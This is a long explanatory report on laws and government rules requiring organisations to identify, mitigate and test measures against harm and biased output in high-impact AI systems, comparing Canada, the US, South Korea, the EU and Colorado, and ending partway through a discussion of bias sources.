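# Reducing harm and biased output in high-impact AI systems: what the law asks for, how to check that the measures work, and what counts as proof

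## The duty to reduce harm and biased output, and where it comes from

A high-impact AI system is one whose use can seriously affect people's rights, safety, livelihood or access to services. Examples include software that ranks job applications so that a recruiter reads only the top fifty, a credit model that predicts whether an applicant will repay a loan, and a triage tool that sorts emergency patients by urgency. Errors in these systems can deprive people of jobs, loans or timely treatment. If the errors fall more heavily on women or on one ethnic group, for example, the system may also discriminate, and against far more people than one prejudiced manager could. European Union law uses the term "high-risk" for much the same category.

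Usually at least two organisations share control of such a system. The provider develops it or makes it available, and the deployer runs it and uses its output. For example, a software firm (the provider) sells a résumé screener to a supermarket chain (the deployer), which uses it to hire cashiers. The software firm chose the training data and knows how the model works, while the supermarket chain sets the cut-off score and sees who gets hired. Neither can easily check for bias on its own, which is a reason to put duties on both.

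Several governments require providers or deployers to find the risks of harm and bias, reduce them, and check that the reduction is real. Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) stated this duty most plainly, though Parliament never passed it. The federal government tabled it in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, which also contained a new privacy law. *Canada Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (Companion document)*, the government's guide to the bill for businesses and the public, justifies the duty on the grounds that human rights commissions can offer redress for discrimination, but people may never learn that a biased system discriminated against them. AIDA would therefore have required businesses to act before anyone complained. It would have covered systems in international and interprovincial trade, but not federal institutions.

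### What sections 8 and 9 required

*Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27* (Austin, Akinremi and Di Felice, 2023) presents the original bill together with the government's later changes. Under section 7 of the original, anyone responsible for an AI system had to assess whether it was high-impact. If it was, section 8 required them to set up measures to "identify, assess and mitigate the risks of harm or biased output" from its use. Section 9 required them to monitor compliance with those measures and how effective they were.

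Section 9 pairs compliance monitoring with an effectiveness check. Compliance monitoring means checking that people carry out a mitigation measure as designed, while an effectiveness check means finding out whether the measure reduces the harm or bias in question.

Suppose a résumé screener marks down gaps in employment and so rejects more women than men. The employer tells recruiters to reread every application that the screener rejected for a gap, and after three months the logs show that they reread 98% of them. If recruiters glance at the low score and confirm nearly every rejection, women still get interviews at the same low rate, and the measure has achieved nothing despite excellent compliance. The interview rate for women may also rise while recruiters skip the rereading, perhaps because a different mix of women applied that season, in which case the measure didn't cause the rise.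 The employer therefore needs to check both whether recruiters reread the applications and whether the interview rate for women changes.

The original bill gave responsibilities to anyone who designed, developed or made available a system or managed its operation. In an example from the Government of Canada's companion document, a university researcher publishes a model and has no duties under the bill, because a model alone is not a complete system. Firm A trains that model on its own data and sells the resulting high-impact system, so it must test and document the system. Firm B runs the system and must check that its use fits the limits Firm A documented, then monitor the system. If the system causes harm, Firm B is liable only if it neglected its own operating duties. On indictment, a company that broke these duties would have faced a fine of up to $10 million or 3% of its global revenue,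 whichever was greater. It could have avoided conviction by proving due diligence, so records of honest checking would have directly helped its legal defence.

### What counted as harm and as biased output

"Harm" meant physical or psychological harm to an individual, damage to an individual's property, or economic loss to an individual.

The definition of "biased output" covered generated content as well as decisions, recommendations and predictions. The output had to treat an individual adversely and "without justification" on one or more grounds listed in the Canadian Human Rights Act, such as race, sex, age or disability. A system that treated Black women unfairly could therefore fall under the definition even if it treated women overall and Black applicants overall fairly. The adverse treatment could be direct or indirect. Indirect treatment includes the use of proxies, which are variables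 that stand in for a protected trait, as postcode can for ethnicity.

The Government of Canada used credit to illustrate when a difference in outcomes is justified. Income often correlates with race and gender, but it also affects whether a person can repay a loan. A difference could count as justified if real-world factors like this made it unavoidable. It would not count as justified if the system amplified the underlying correlation, or gave particular people unfair results because of a protected trait. The principle is sensible enough, but it is incomplete as a test. A lender would have to work out how much of a gap in approvals income explains, and neither the bill nor the companion document gives a method for doing so or says how large an unexplained gap would be acceptable. Section 36 let the cabinet define by regulation what did and did not count as justification.

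The definition also had an exception for outputs whose "purpose and effect" are to prevent or reduce disadvantages that a group suffers on the prohibited grounds. It would protect something like a hiring tool that deliberately brings more disabled applicants to a recruiter's attention. Because the exception required effect as well as purpose, the firm would have needed to show that its adjustment reduced the disadvantage, which is itself an effectiveness check.

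### The amendments of November 2023

In November 2023, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, the ministry in charge of the bill, sent the House of Commons industry committee a full set of amendments and its reasons for them. The minister, François-Philippe Champagne, wrote that stakeholders and parliamentarians had most consistently asked for more clarity.

The original had left the criteria for "high-impact" to regulations. The amendments put seven classes of use into a schedule:

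- employment decisions, from recruitment to dismissal;
- decisions on whether people get a service, at what cost and in what order;
- biometric identification without consent, and biometric assessment of behaviour or state of mind;
- moderation and ranking of content on online platforms;
- health care and emergency services, apart from medical devices, which Health Canada already reviews;
- decisions by courts and administrative bodies;
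- police work.

They also replaced the catch-all "person responsible" with separate duties for those who supply a machine learning model, those who make a high-impact system available, and those who manage its operations.

Section 10 changed the duty most. Before first release, the provider would have had to assess the adverse impacts of the intended use and any other reasonably foreseeable use, establish measures against the risks of harm or biased output, and make sure those measures had been tested for effectiveness. The original bill contained a duty to monitor effectiveness but no explicit requirement to test before release. Under section 11, the deployer would then have had to establish and test its own measures, provide human oversight, and give users a way to send feedback. Testing again is reasonable because the deployer's applicants or patients may be quite different from the people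 in the provider's data.

Section 11 also required a deployer to investigate if it had reasonable grounds to suspect that its system had caused serious harm, or that its measures were not effective against a risk of serious harm. If the suspicion proved right, the deployer had to stop the system until new or modified measures would mitigate the risk, report to the AI and Data Commissioner, and notify the Commissioner when the system resumed. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada explained that this included near misses, where only luck or outside intervention had prevented the harm. The ministry's examples of serious harm were death and bodily harm. A measure against biased output could therefore have failed completely without this provision requiring the deployer to switch the system off, unless serious harm was also at stake.

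A measure can also stop working because somebody changes the system around it. Section 10.2 therefore treated a system as a distinct one if it moved to another class of use, if its risks changed, or if any other change meant that the mitigation measures "could be less effective". The provider would then apparently have had to meet the pre-release conditions again, including the tests. The threshold was low, since a possible loss of effectiveness was enough.

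A further amendment, section 12, required providers and deployers to keep a written accountability framework covering staff roles and reporting lines, policies on risk and data, and training. Deployers also had to include a procedure for staff to report measures against serious harm that were not working. The framework had to take account of the size of the business and the risks of the system. Another amendment, section 15, allowed the Commissioner to carry out an audit directly, enter business premises, copy data and test the AI system, given reasonable grounds to believe that someone had broken the rules or was likely to. In the original text, the minister could only order the company to audit itself or hire an independent auditor. The power to run tests would have let the Commissioner check a measure without relying on the company's figures.

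The amended text also has no express counterpart to the original duty to monitor compliance with mitigation measures; deployers would instead have kept records showing that they complied with section 11. This change emphasizes effectiveness, which is probably right, but a disappointing test result is hard to interpret if nobody knows whether staff applied the measure. More oddly, the amendments required a qualified third party to assess compliance before the release of a general-purpose system (one suited to many fields and purposes) but set no such requirement for a high-impact system.

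### What the bill left to regulations

The words "in accordance with the regulations" qualified nearly every duty in AIDA. Under the original bill, regulations would have determined which systems were high-impact, what the mitigation and monitoring measures had to involve, what "material harm" a company had to report to the minister, who was qualified to conduct an audit, and how administrative penalties would work. The Government of Canada expected the regulations to take effect at least two years after the bill passed, allowing six months for consultation, twelve for drafting, three for consultation on the draft and three more before the rules came into force. The bill never passed, so nobody wrote the regulations.

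The amendments moved the list of high-impact uses into the bill itself but left the content of the tests open. Deployers would have tested according to regulations. For providers, the paragraph on effectiveness tests did not mention regulations, although the cabinet could have made some for that section. Neither provision specified how many people a test should cover, what a company should compare its results with, or how much residual risk (the risk that remains once the measures are in place) was acceptable. The companion document's sample measures are just as general: assessing the biases that the choice of dataset may introduce, evaluating and validating the system, and logging and monitoring its output.

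There is a fair argument for leaving the details to regulations, since a single test in the statute would have suited neither hiring nor hospital triage well. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada expected the regulations for police systems to differ from those for health care, and wanted low-risk uses within a class to need little mitigation. But a company reading AIDA would have learned that it had to test whether its measures worked, and almost nothing about how to test them or what evidence a regulator would accept.

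### Collective harm and the independence of the enforcer

Every part of the definition of harm referred to an individual, so it did not cover damage to a community or to public life. During consultation, stakeholders urged the government to also consider broad effects on society and human rights. The Government of Canada answered in the companion document that individuals may suffer a harm separately or across a whole group, with harm across a group being more severe, and that the duty to assess and mitigate bias would itself protect historically marginalised communities.

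The 2023 amendments partly addressed the critics' concerns. Before adding or removing a class of high-impact use, the cabinet would have had to consider adverse impacts on society and the economy, and the ministry listed content moderation and ranking because of its cumulative effect on society. Section 10 would have required providers to assess "adverse impacts" without limiting these to individuals. Yet the duties to mitigate and test still covered only "harm or biased output", and the definition of harm did not change. The critics had the stronger argument on this point, because a platform might have had to assess how its ranking system affected public debate without any duty under that section to do anything about it.

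The second complaint was about who would enforce the law. The original bill gave enforcement powers to the minister of industry, whose department also promotes the AI industry. The minister could designate a senior official as Commissioner but did not have to. Some stakeholders saw a conflict of interest. The government replied in the companion document that AI regulation was new and would change quickly, so enforcement and policy had to be closely coordinated in the early years, under the minister's direction. It added that prosecutors, not the minister, would decide whether to prosecute.

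The government's later amendments would have given the Commissioner more independence than the original bill did, but much less than a separate agency would have had. They would have transferred the investigative powers in sections 13 to 15 to the Commissioner, required an annual public report, and obliged the Commissioner to refuse, with written reasons, any ministerial audit request that lacked reasonable grounds. But Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada acknowledged that the Commissioner would still have sat inside the ministry and that the minister would have kept the power to order remedies. If the minister had not designated a Commissioner, the minister would have exercised the Commissioner's powers too.

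### The end of the bill, and Canada's proposals since

The committee had not finished its work on C-27 when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced the prorogation of Parliament on 6 January 2025. Unfinished government bills die when a session is prorogued, so C-27 died. According to Fasken's *Bill C-36* (2026), AIDA and the decision to tie privacy reform to it had drawn wide criticism and slowed the whole package.

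None of the government's main proposals since then revives the duty in sections 8 and 9. The Government of Canada's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), published on 4 June, comes closest in its description of the problem. It names hiring, lending, health care and public services as places where AI will make consequential decisions, and promises to protect vulnerable groups from algorithmic bias. The actions that follow are privacy and online safety laws, $50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, support for technical standards, and a Trusted AI Certification program to help people identify trustworthy products. Certification might one day involve checks on bias measures, but the strategy does not require companies to carry them out. McCarthy Tétrault's *Canada's National AI Strategy* (2026), another law firm's reading, tells clients to expect targeted rules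 on particular risks rather than a single overarching AI law.

Bill C-36, the privacy bill, followed on 15 June 2026. It would give people a right to an explanation of automated predictions, recommendations and decisions that have a "legal or similarly significant effect", and a right to make written representations to an employee who can review the decision. According to Fasken, the bill also requires a privacy impact assessment in some situations. A company that relies on its own legitimate interest to use personal data without consent must first identify and mitigate reasonably foreseeable adverse effects. That wording resembles section 8, but the duty depends on why the company uses the data, not on what its system does to people. The rights to explanation and review do not make up for this, because they help a person who already suspects that a decision was wrong, and bias usually shows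 only when somebody compares outcomes across many people.

Gowling WLG's *Ottawa tables long-awaited federal privacy reform legislation* confirms that C-36 contains no AI-specific legislation like AIDA. The Canadian Civil Liberties Association's *Proposed Bill C-36, Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act* objects that the bill fails to deal meaningfully with well-documented AI harms. The official record, the Parliament of Canada's *C-36, 45th Parliament, 1st session* (2026), showed the bill at second reading in July 2026. The bill cannot take full effect on its own, because its regulator is a commission that another bill, C-34, would create.

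Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act, dates from 10 June 2026. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) identifies a temporary ban on social media accounts for under-16s as its centrepiece, alongside new duties for AI chatbot services. The Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act* says regulated chatbot services would have to take steps to lower the risk that the chatbot communicates harmful content. The Canadian Press' *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'* (2026) also reports a general duty to act "responsibly" and crisis protocols for cases of self-harm, suicide or violence. These provisions amount to a duty to mitigate harm, and are the closest proposal to section 8 now before Parliament. But they concern what chatbots communicate to their users. Biased decisions are a different kind of harm, and a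 résumé screener, credit model or triage tool that only produces scores is a different kind of system.

Like AIDA, C-34 leaves details to future regulations. Geist, in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (2026), counted dozens of key issues that the government had deferred this way, and reported that one member of Parliament defended the approach by claiming that the alternative was a 1,500-page bill. The Commons heritage committee planned at least 16 hours of hearings from mid-November. By 5 December, when MediaPolicy.ca published *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026), the responsible minister, Marc Miller, had defended the bill before the committee, and its text could still change.

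## What the rules in other jurisdictions and in government require

The end of AIDA left Canadian companies without a duty of this kind. Comparable rules apply to the Canadian government's own systems, to US federal agencies, and to companies in South Korea and the European Union. Colorado passed a similar law but repealed it. The rules differ most in how much a system must influence a decision before they apply, and in whether anyone must show that a mitigation measure works.

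### Canada's directive for its own departments

Canada's Treasury Board, the cabinet committee in charge of government administration, issued the Directive on Automated Decision-Making in 2019, and it is in force. It applies to most federal departments and to any system they use to make an administrative decision, such as whether to approve a benefit claim, even if the system only helps an official decide.

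A department first fills in the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that scores the planned system and assigns it a level, from little impact (Level I) to very high and irreversible impact (Level IV). It must publish the result before launch. At every level, the department must test the data and the model for unintended bias before launch, monitor outcomes afterwards, and keep a record of the system's decisions. From Level II up, at least one qualified expert must peer review the system, and the department must publish a summary. Level IV requires two experts. At Levels III and IV, a human must make the final decision.

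A weakness of the scoring is that departments get credit for having safeguards without having to show that they work. If a department's reported safeguards earn at least 80% of the available mitigation points, the questionnaire takes 15% off the impact score. A system that scored 55% would then drop from Level III to Level II, and the department could let it make decisions without a person. The directive requires departments to publish how effectively a system meets its programme's objectives, but a benefits system can meet an objective such as clearing a backlog quickly and still wrongly reject disabled claimants more often than others. A department that breaks the directive faces consequences within government but no fine.

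### What M-25-21 requires of US agencies

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) directs US federal agencies to adopt AI faster and to apply minimum safeguards to high-impact uses. It is memorandum M-25-21, issued by the director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises the agencies. The safeguards bind nearly all of the executive branch, apart from intelligence agencies and national security systems.

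A use is high-impact if the AI's output "serves as a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil rights, health and safety, or access to jobs, credit, housing and government services. Fifteen categories of use are presumed to be high-impact, including screening applicants for federal jobs, detecting benefit fraud, diagnosing patients and predicting crime. An agency can overcome the presumption if an official explains in writing to the agency's chief AI officer why the use does not meet the definition. The agency must generally publish a summary of that reasoning.

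Agencies must apply seven minimum practices to every high-impact use:

- Test the system before deployment in a way that reflects real-world outcomes, and write a plan to mitigate its risks. If the vendor withholds the code, model and data, the agency can query the system and study its outputs, or send the vendor test data and get the results back.
- Complete an impact assessment before deployment. It covers the expected benefit compared with the existing process, the quality of the data, effects on civil rights and privacy, planned mitigation measures, costs and a schedule for reassessment. Somebody in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews it, and an official signs to accept the risk.
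- Monitor the system in use for adverse impacts, including possible breaches of civil rights law, and for changes in the system, its data or its context.
- Train the staff who operate it, and assess them.
- Provide human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable.
- Give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate.
- Collect feedback from users and the public, and use it in decisions about the system.

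None of these explicitly requires an agency to show that a mitigation measure reduces the harm it targets. The closest is Vought's procurement advice, which encourages agencies to keep testing the AI they buy and the "associated risk management measures", including in real-world conditions. Monitoring for adverse impacts might reveal that a measure has failed, but an agency could comply by monitoring the system as a whole without examining the measure.

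A chief AI officer may waive a practice for a particular system after finding, in writing, that following the practice would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days of granting it and recertify it every year. Pilots are exempt if they are small and short, the chief AI officer certifies them, people can opt in or out where possible, and the agency applies the practices where practicable.

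The deadline for everything else was 3 April 2026. By then, agencies had to document the practices for each high-impact use or safely stop using the AI. The memorandum sets no fine and creates no rights for the public, so anyone harmed by a non-compliant system would have to rely on other law.

### The April 2026 deadline and the audits since

When the deadline passed, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*). The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) had the most to do. It filled in all nine compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, which include tools that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams. It also retired four other uses or moved them back to pre-deployment, so the requirements no longer applied to them.

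Smaller agencies had far fewer systems but still left gaps. NASA told FedScoop that its single high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that the monitoring protocols were still in progress and no independent review had been completed. The State Department listed no established appeal process for either of its two remaining high-impact uses. The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Justice, Health and Human Services, and Homeland Security had not posted updated inventories or replied.

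Other agencies reclassified systems as not high-impact. The Environmental Protection Agency did this for a records management system, and the Department of Energy did it for two Microsoft Copilot tools. The Copilot decision is easy to defend, since a general office assistant is rarely the principal basis for a decision. The Department of Energy also had one of the only waivers. Oddly, it covered a document search tool that the department had classed as not high-impact, which meant it didn't need a waiver.

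Homeland Security updated its AI inventory in July, and FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) compares it with the January version. Customs and Border Protection had downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers without giving a reason and removed the safeguards it had previously listed. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) relabelled a licence plate tracking tool as a pilot, which exempts it from most of the practices, although the department said the tool had been operating since September 2025. ICE also retired a résumé screener that it had deployed in January, and its "Hurricane Score", which since 2019 had rated noncitizens from one to five on how likely they were to abscond. The department did not explain the retirements, so outsiders cannot tell whether the new rules forced them. If they did, that would be the best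 evidence so far that the duty to stop works in practice.

An inventory field shows only what an agency reports about itself. In September 2026, two inspectors general examined the work behind the entries. The Treasury's tax inspector looked at how the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had checked the data behind its AI, and FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (2026) reports that four of the five cases had no testing documentation. IRS managers said they had done the checks but had not prioritized documenting them. They may well have done them, but without records nobody can repeat the checks or compare later results with them. The IRS promised to complete impact assessments for its deployed high-impact uses as of November, seven months after the deadline.

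The other audit concerned the Small Business Administration (SBA), which lends to small firms. According to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*, the agency published no AI inventory from 2021 through 2024. Its first inventory, published in March 2026, identified no high-impact uses. The SBA's inspector general found that the agency had no process for identifying them. According to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026), the inspector general singled out a pilot for detecting fraud in pandemic loans, which was missing from the inventory. SBA managers said the pilot wasn't high-impact, even though the model might flag loans as fraudulent. The inspector general disagreed, and M-25-21 supports that view because it lists detecting fraudulent use of government services among the uses presumed to be high-impact.

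### The argument over "principal basis"

The SBA's managers used a common argument. According to FedScoop, Homeland Security classed ELITE, a Palantir tool that produces leads for immigration officers, as not high-impact in January, arguing that it supplies only address data and that its outputs are not a principal basis for decisions.

Across government, GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) counts 3,611 reported uses, of which agencies called 445 high-impact. The VA accounts for 215 of those, including tools not yet deployed. Agencies listed another 110 uses as presumed high-impact "but determined not", according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. High-impact uses made up 12% of the inventory, down from roughly 16% under the equivalent Biden-era labels in 2024. Part of that fall happened because NASA began listing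 hundreds of research projects, which enlarged the total. Without NASA, the 2025 share is about 14%.

Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that it can be very hard to tell whether an output is a principal basis for a decision, and that it would be much easier to ask whether AI is part of the decision-making process. Canada's directive uses roughly that broader test. M-25-21 itself states that AI can create risks when it "merely informs" a decision and a human oversees the result. The narrower principal-basis test still has a purpose, because without it agencies might have to run seven practices on every search tool that an official consults.

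In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, backed a narrow reading of "high-impact". Its director, Kupor (2026), in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, advised agencies that résumé screening is typically not high-impact if the AI summarises an application against the job criteria and an official then reviews the underlying documents and decides on that basis, since the decision then rests on the official's own judgement. The output must also point to the documents behind it, and the agency must check accuracy by sampling, especially for decisions that remove an applicant. If officials simply ratify the AI's output, the use counts as high-impact even if the process formally includes a review.

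Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, welcomed the clear instructions but objected to this part. He told FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) that a tool's summaries and recommendations about a candidate will logically have a large influence on who gets the job, yet the tool would be exempt from the minimum practices. OPM's chief information officer, Adam Starr, replied in effect that "overly cautious" agencies had been treating any AI in hiring as high-impact.

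Kupor's test is reasonable in principle, but it depends on what officials do with the files. A screening tool saves the most time when officials read less, so they are under pressure to approve its output. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reported in October that an Agriculture Department official called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts. Once an agency classes a tool as not high-impact, M-25-21 no longer requires the monitoring that could reveal whether officials are reviewing the files. Kupor's sampling condition only partly fills that gap, because it checks whether the AI is accurate, not whether officials exercise independent judgment.

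In 2026 OPM also removed the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures from its regulations, after the Justice Department concluded that the guidelines were unlawful. They were a check on federal hiring, with long-standing rules for testing whether a selection procedure disadvantages a group.

Another OMB memorandum, M-26-04 of December 2025, concerns "unbiased" AI in a different sense. It requires the language models that agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. An agency could buy a chatbot that meets this standard and still use a résumé screener that unfairly rejects disabled applicants.

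### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It defines high-impact AI as AI that significantly affects human life, safety or fundamental rights in sectors such as health care, transport and hiring. According to the law firm Cooley, the Act covers businesses that develop and provide AI and businesses that offer products or services incorporating it. These categories do not match the European distinction between provider and deployer. On Cooley's description, a supermarket that uses purchased software to screen its own job applicants might have no duties under the Act, but the firm that sold the software would.

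Article 33 requires these businesses to assess before deployment whether their AI is high-impact, and they can ask the Ministry of Science and ICT to decide. Under Article 34 they must then run a risk management plan, explain the AI's outcomes and main criteria, protect users, provide human supervision, and document their safety and trust measures. The plan continues while the system is in use, but the article sets no test of whether the plan reduces harm.

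Article 35 requires only an effort to assess impacts on fundamental rights. There is still some commercial incentive to do the assessment, because government bodies must give priority to products that have been assessed.

The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters, reports that an enforcement decree took effect on the same day as the Act. The ministry has since issued guidelines on deciding what is high-impact, on operators' duties and on impact assessment. It has also promised to generally defer investigations and fines for a grace period of at least a year, except where serious social harm has occurred, such as loss of life or human rights violations. The guide does not explain whether discriminatory hiring would count as serious social harm.

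The fines are small. Cooley puts the maximum at 30 million won, about $21,000, for failing to notify users about AI, failing to appoint a local representative, refusing an inspection or disobeying a corrective order. Lacking a risk management plan is not on that list, so a company would apparently be fined only if it ignored an order to correct the problem. The ministry can also suspend a service that threatens safety, which would hurt a large company more than the maximum fine.

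### The European Union

The EU's AI Act comes closest to what AIDA attempted. Its list of high-risk uses includes recruitment, credit scoring and emergency triage, and it also treats AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. A provider can argue that a listed system poses no significant risk because, for example, it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider can't make this argument if the system profiles people, which means evaluating personal traits such as their likely performance at work. A tool that ranks job applicants on their suitability would therefore stay high-risk even if a recruiter reread every file, which is the opposite of OPM's conclusion.

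Most of the duties fall on the provider, which Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires to manage risk throughout the system's life. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse. It must then remove or reduce them through design as far as technically feasible, add controls for those it cannot remove, and give deployers the information and training they need. The remaining risk must be acceptable. The provider must use testing to find the most suitable measures, and before release it must test the system against metrics and thresholds it defined in advance. Setting thresholds in advance prevents the provider from choosing ones it already knows the system will pass.

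Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires providers to examine training, validation and test data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. EU law also gives limited permission to process sensitive data for this purpose. Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy and robustness, and covers feedback loops in systems that keep learning. If a hiring screener retrains on the people recruiters hired, it gets no data on how well the women it rejected would have performed, so its errors can reinforce themselves. Article 17 requires the provider to have a written quality management system that covers test procedures, record-keeping and staff responsibilities.

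Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime after release. Under Article 9, the provider must use those data in the risk assessment, so it should find out when a measure has failed and adopt a new one. These requirements are the closest the Act comes to the effectiveness check in section 9 of AIDA.

Deployers have lighter duties. Article 26 requires them to follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, ensure the input data they control are relevant and representative, monitor the system's operation, and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. AIDA's amended text would have required a shutdown only for serious harm, so the EU rule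 covers more cases of discrimination.

Article 27 also requires a fundamental rights impact assessment before first use, but mainly from public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and companies that score credit or price life and health insurance. A bank would have to do one for its credit model, but a supermarket chain would not have to do one for its résumé screener, even though the chain sets the cut-off score.

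A provider whose system does not comply must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. Breaching the main provider or deployer duties can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. None of this applies yet, because the EU postponed the high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Act also does not set an acceptable level of residual bias, though technical standards may partly fill that gap.

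### Colorado's repealed law

Colorado's legislature passed the first broad US state law on the subject, SB 24-205, in 2024. It would have required developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination" in decisions about jobs, loans, housing, health care and similar matters. It covered any system that was a "substantial factor" in such a decision, meaning that it assisted the decision and could alter the result. That definition would probably have included a system that writes summaries for an OPM official, even if the official uses them carefully.

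Deployers would have needed a risk management programme and an impact assessment, renewed each year and after any substantial modification. They would also have had to review each system annually for algorithmic discrimination. This review came closer to checking results than anything in M-25-21, though the Act gave no method for it. People who received an adverse decision could have asked for the reasons, corrected their data and appealed. A deployer that discovered discrimination would have had 90 days to tell the state's attorney general, who alone could enforce the law. Small deployers would have been exempt from several duties.

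Governor Jared Polis signed the bill in May 2024 but listed his objections to it. He worried that complex compliance rules would burden small companies and that states would create a patchwork of laws. He also objected that the Act regulated results regardless of intent, while discrimination law generally targets intentional conduct. Supporters answered, much as Canada's government had argued for AIDA, that a law that relies on complaints will miss most of the harm. On bias, the supporters' argument is stronger, because a screening tool has no intentions and an employer who buys one may sincerely want to be fair. The objection about cost is harder to dismiss, because following the Act's procedures would have given a company a legal presumption of reasonable care, and some companies would have produced the paperwork without examining their results closely.

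The legislature first delayed the Act's start from February to June 2026, then repealed it in May through SB 26-189, weeks before it was due to take effect. Because the Act never took effect, nobody knows whether its annual reviews would have found any problems.

### The rules side by side

| Rule | Who must act | Before use | During use | Records | On failure | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
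| Canada's directive | Most federal departments | Impact questionnaire and bias test; peer review from Level II | Outcome monitoring | Published assessment; record of decisions | Consequences inside government | In force |
| US M-25-21 | Federal agencies, except intelligence | Testing and impact assessment with independent review | Monitoring for adverse impacts; human oversight | Assessment, inventory, waivers | Stop the AI; no fine | In force; deadline passed 3 April 2026 |
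| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Businesses that develop AI or offer products containing it | Check for high-impact status; effort to assess rights impact | Risk management plan; human supervision | Documents on safety and trust measures | Corrective order or suspension; fine up to 30 million won | In force; most fines deferred until at least January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Providers and deployers | Risk management, data checks and tests against preset thresholds; rights assessment for some deployers | Performance monitoring by providers; oversight by deployers | Technical documentation, quality system, logs | Correction, suspension or recall; fine up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | High-risk duties apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
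| Colorado's SB 24-205 | Developers and deployers | Impact assessment and risk programme | Annual review for discrimination | Impact assessments | Report within 90 days; action by the attorney general | Repealed in May 2026; never took effect |

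## Finding the ways a system could cause harm or bias

Most of these rules require an organisation to find a system's risks before the system is used, but don't specify how. Product safety engineers already do this by starting from a hazard (a potential source of harm) and working out which events could lead from it to an injury. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft from the European standards bodies written to support the EU AI Act, adapts this method to AI.

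### From intended use to harm

Under the draft, the provider first states the system's intended purpose, lists reasonably foreseeable misuse, and notes which characteristics of the system affect risk. The provider then identifies hazards and the situations in which they could hurt someone, and afterwards estimates how likely and how severe each harm is.

A system's intended purpose includes the context and conditions of use, and the vendor's sales material helps define it, as do the instructions. If a vendor describes a score as advice in the manual but advertises automatic shortlists in a brochure, it has to consider automatic shortlists too. Misuse need not be malicious. A busy recruiter who treats a ranking as a rejection list is misusing it, and the vendor could easily foresee that.

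The team should also list the people affected, including those who never touch the system. EDPS's *Guidance for Risk Management of Artificial Intelligence systems* (2025), from the data protection authority for EU institutions, then splits each risk into a source, an event, a consequence and a control, and collects the risks in a register. Here is one entry for the supermarket chain that buys a résumé screener to hire cashiers:

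| Step | What the team writes down | How it could check |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Rank applicants so that recruiters read the strongest first; a recruiter decides | Compare the manual, contract and sales material |
| Foreseeable misuse | Recruiters reject everyone below the top 50 unread; a manager reuses the scores to choose supervisors | Watch recruiters at work and read the logs |
| People affected | Applicants, recruiters, applicants' families, staff who cover unfilled shifts | Ask store staff and job centres |
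| Source | The vendor trained the model on past employees, few of whom had taken career breaks | Examine the training data |
| Hazard | The model marks down gaps in employment | Score the same résumé with and without a gap |
| Events | A woman returning from three years of childcare ranks 140th of 400; the recruiter stops at 50; the software sends a rejection | Follow real applications through the process |
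| Harm | She loses a wage; if more women than men take such breaks, women get fewer interviews | Compare interview rates for women and men |
| Existing control | Recruiters can reopen a rejected application | Count how often they do |

The low score does little damage if recruiters read all 400 applications. But the supermarket chain's cut-off makes it harmful, so a vendor that examines only its model could miss this risk.

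One hazard can also lead to several harms. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) traced 791 published measures of AI systems from the attribute measured to a hazard and then to a harm, and sorted the harms into five categories: allocative, representational, quality of service, interpersonal, and harm to social systems. The lost wage is an allocative harm. If the screener also steers women towards part-time jobs, it reinforces a stereotype. This is a representational harm, and comparing interview rates would not reveal it.

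### Where bias comes from

Researchers do not agree on a list of causes. Meding (2025), in *It's complicated*, cites one scheme with five categories and another with 21. Six causes cover most of what an assessment team needs to look for:

- Unrepresentative data: a health model trained mostly on urban hospitals may work worse for rural patients.
- Biased labels (the outcomes a model learns to predict): a hiring tool learns from supervisors' ratings that already reflect prejudice.
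- Proxies: a lender deletes ethnicity from its data but keeps postcode.
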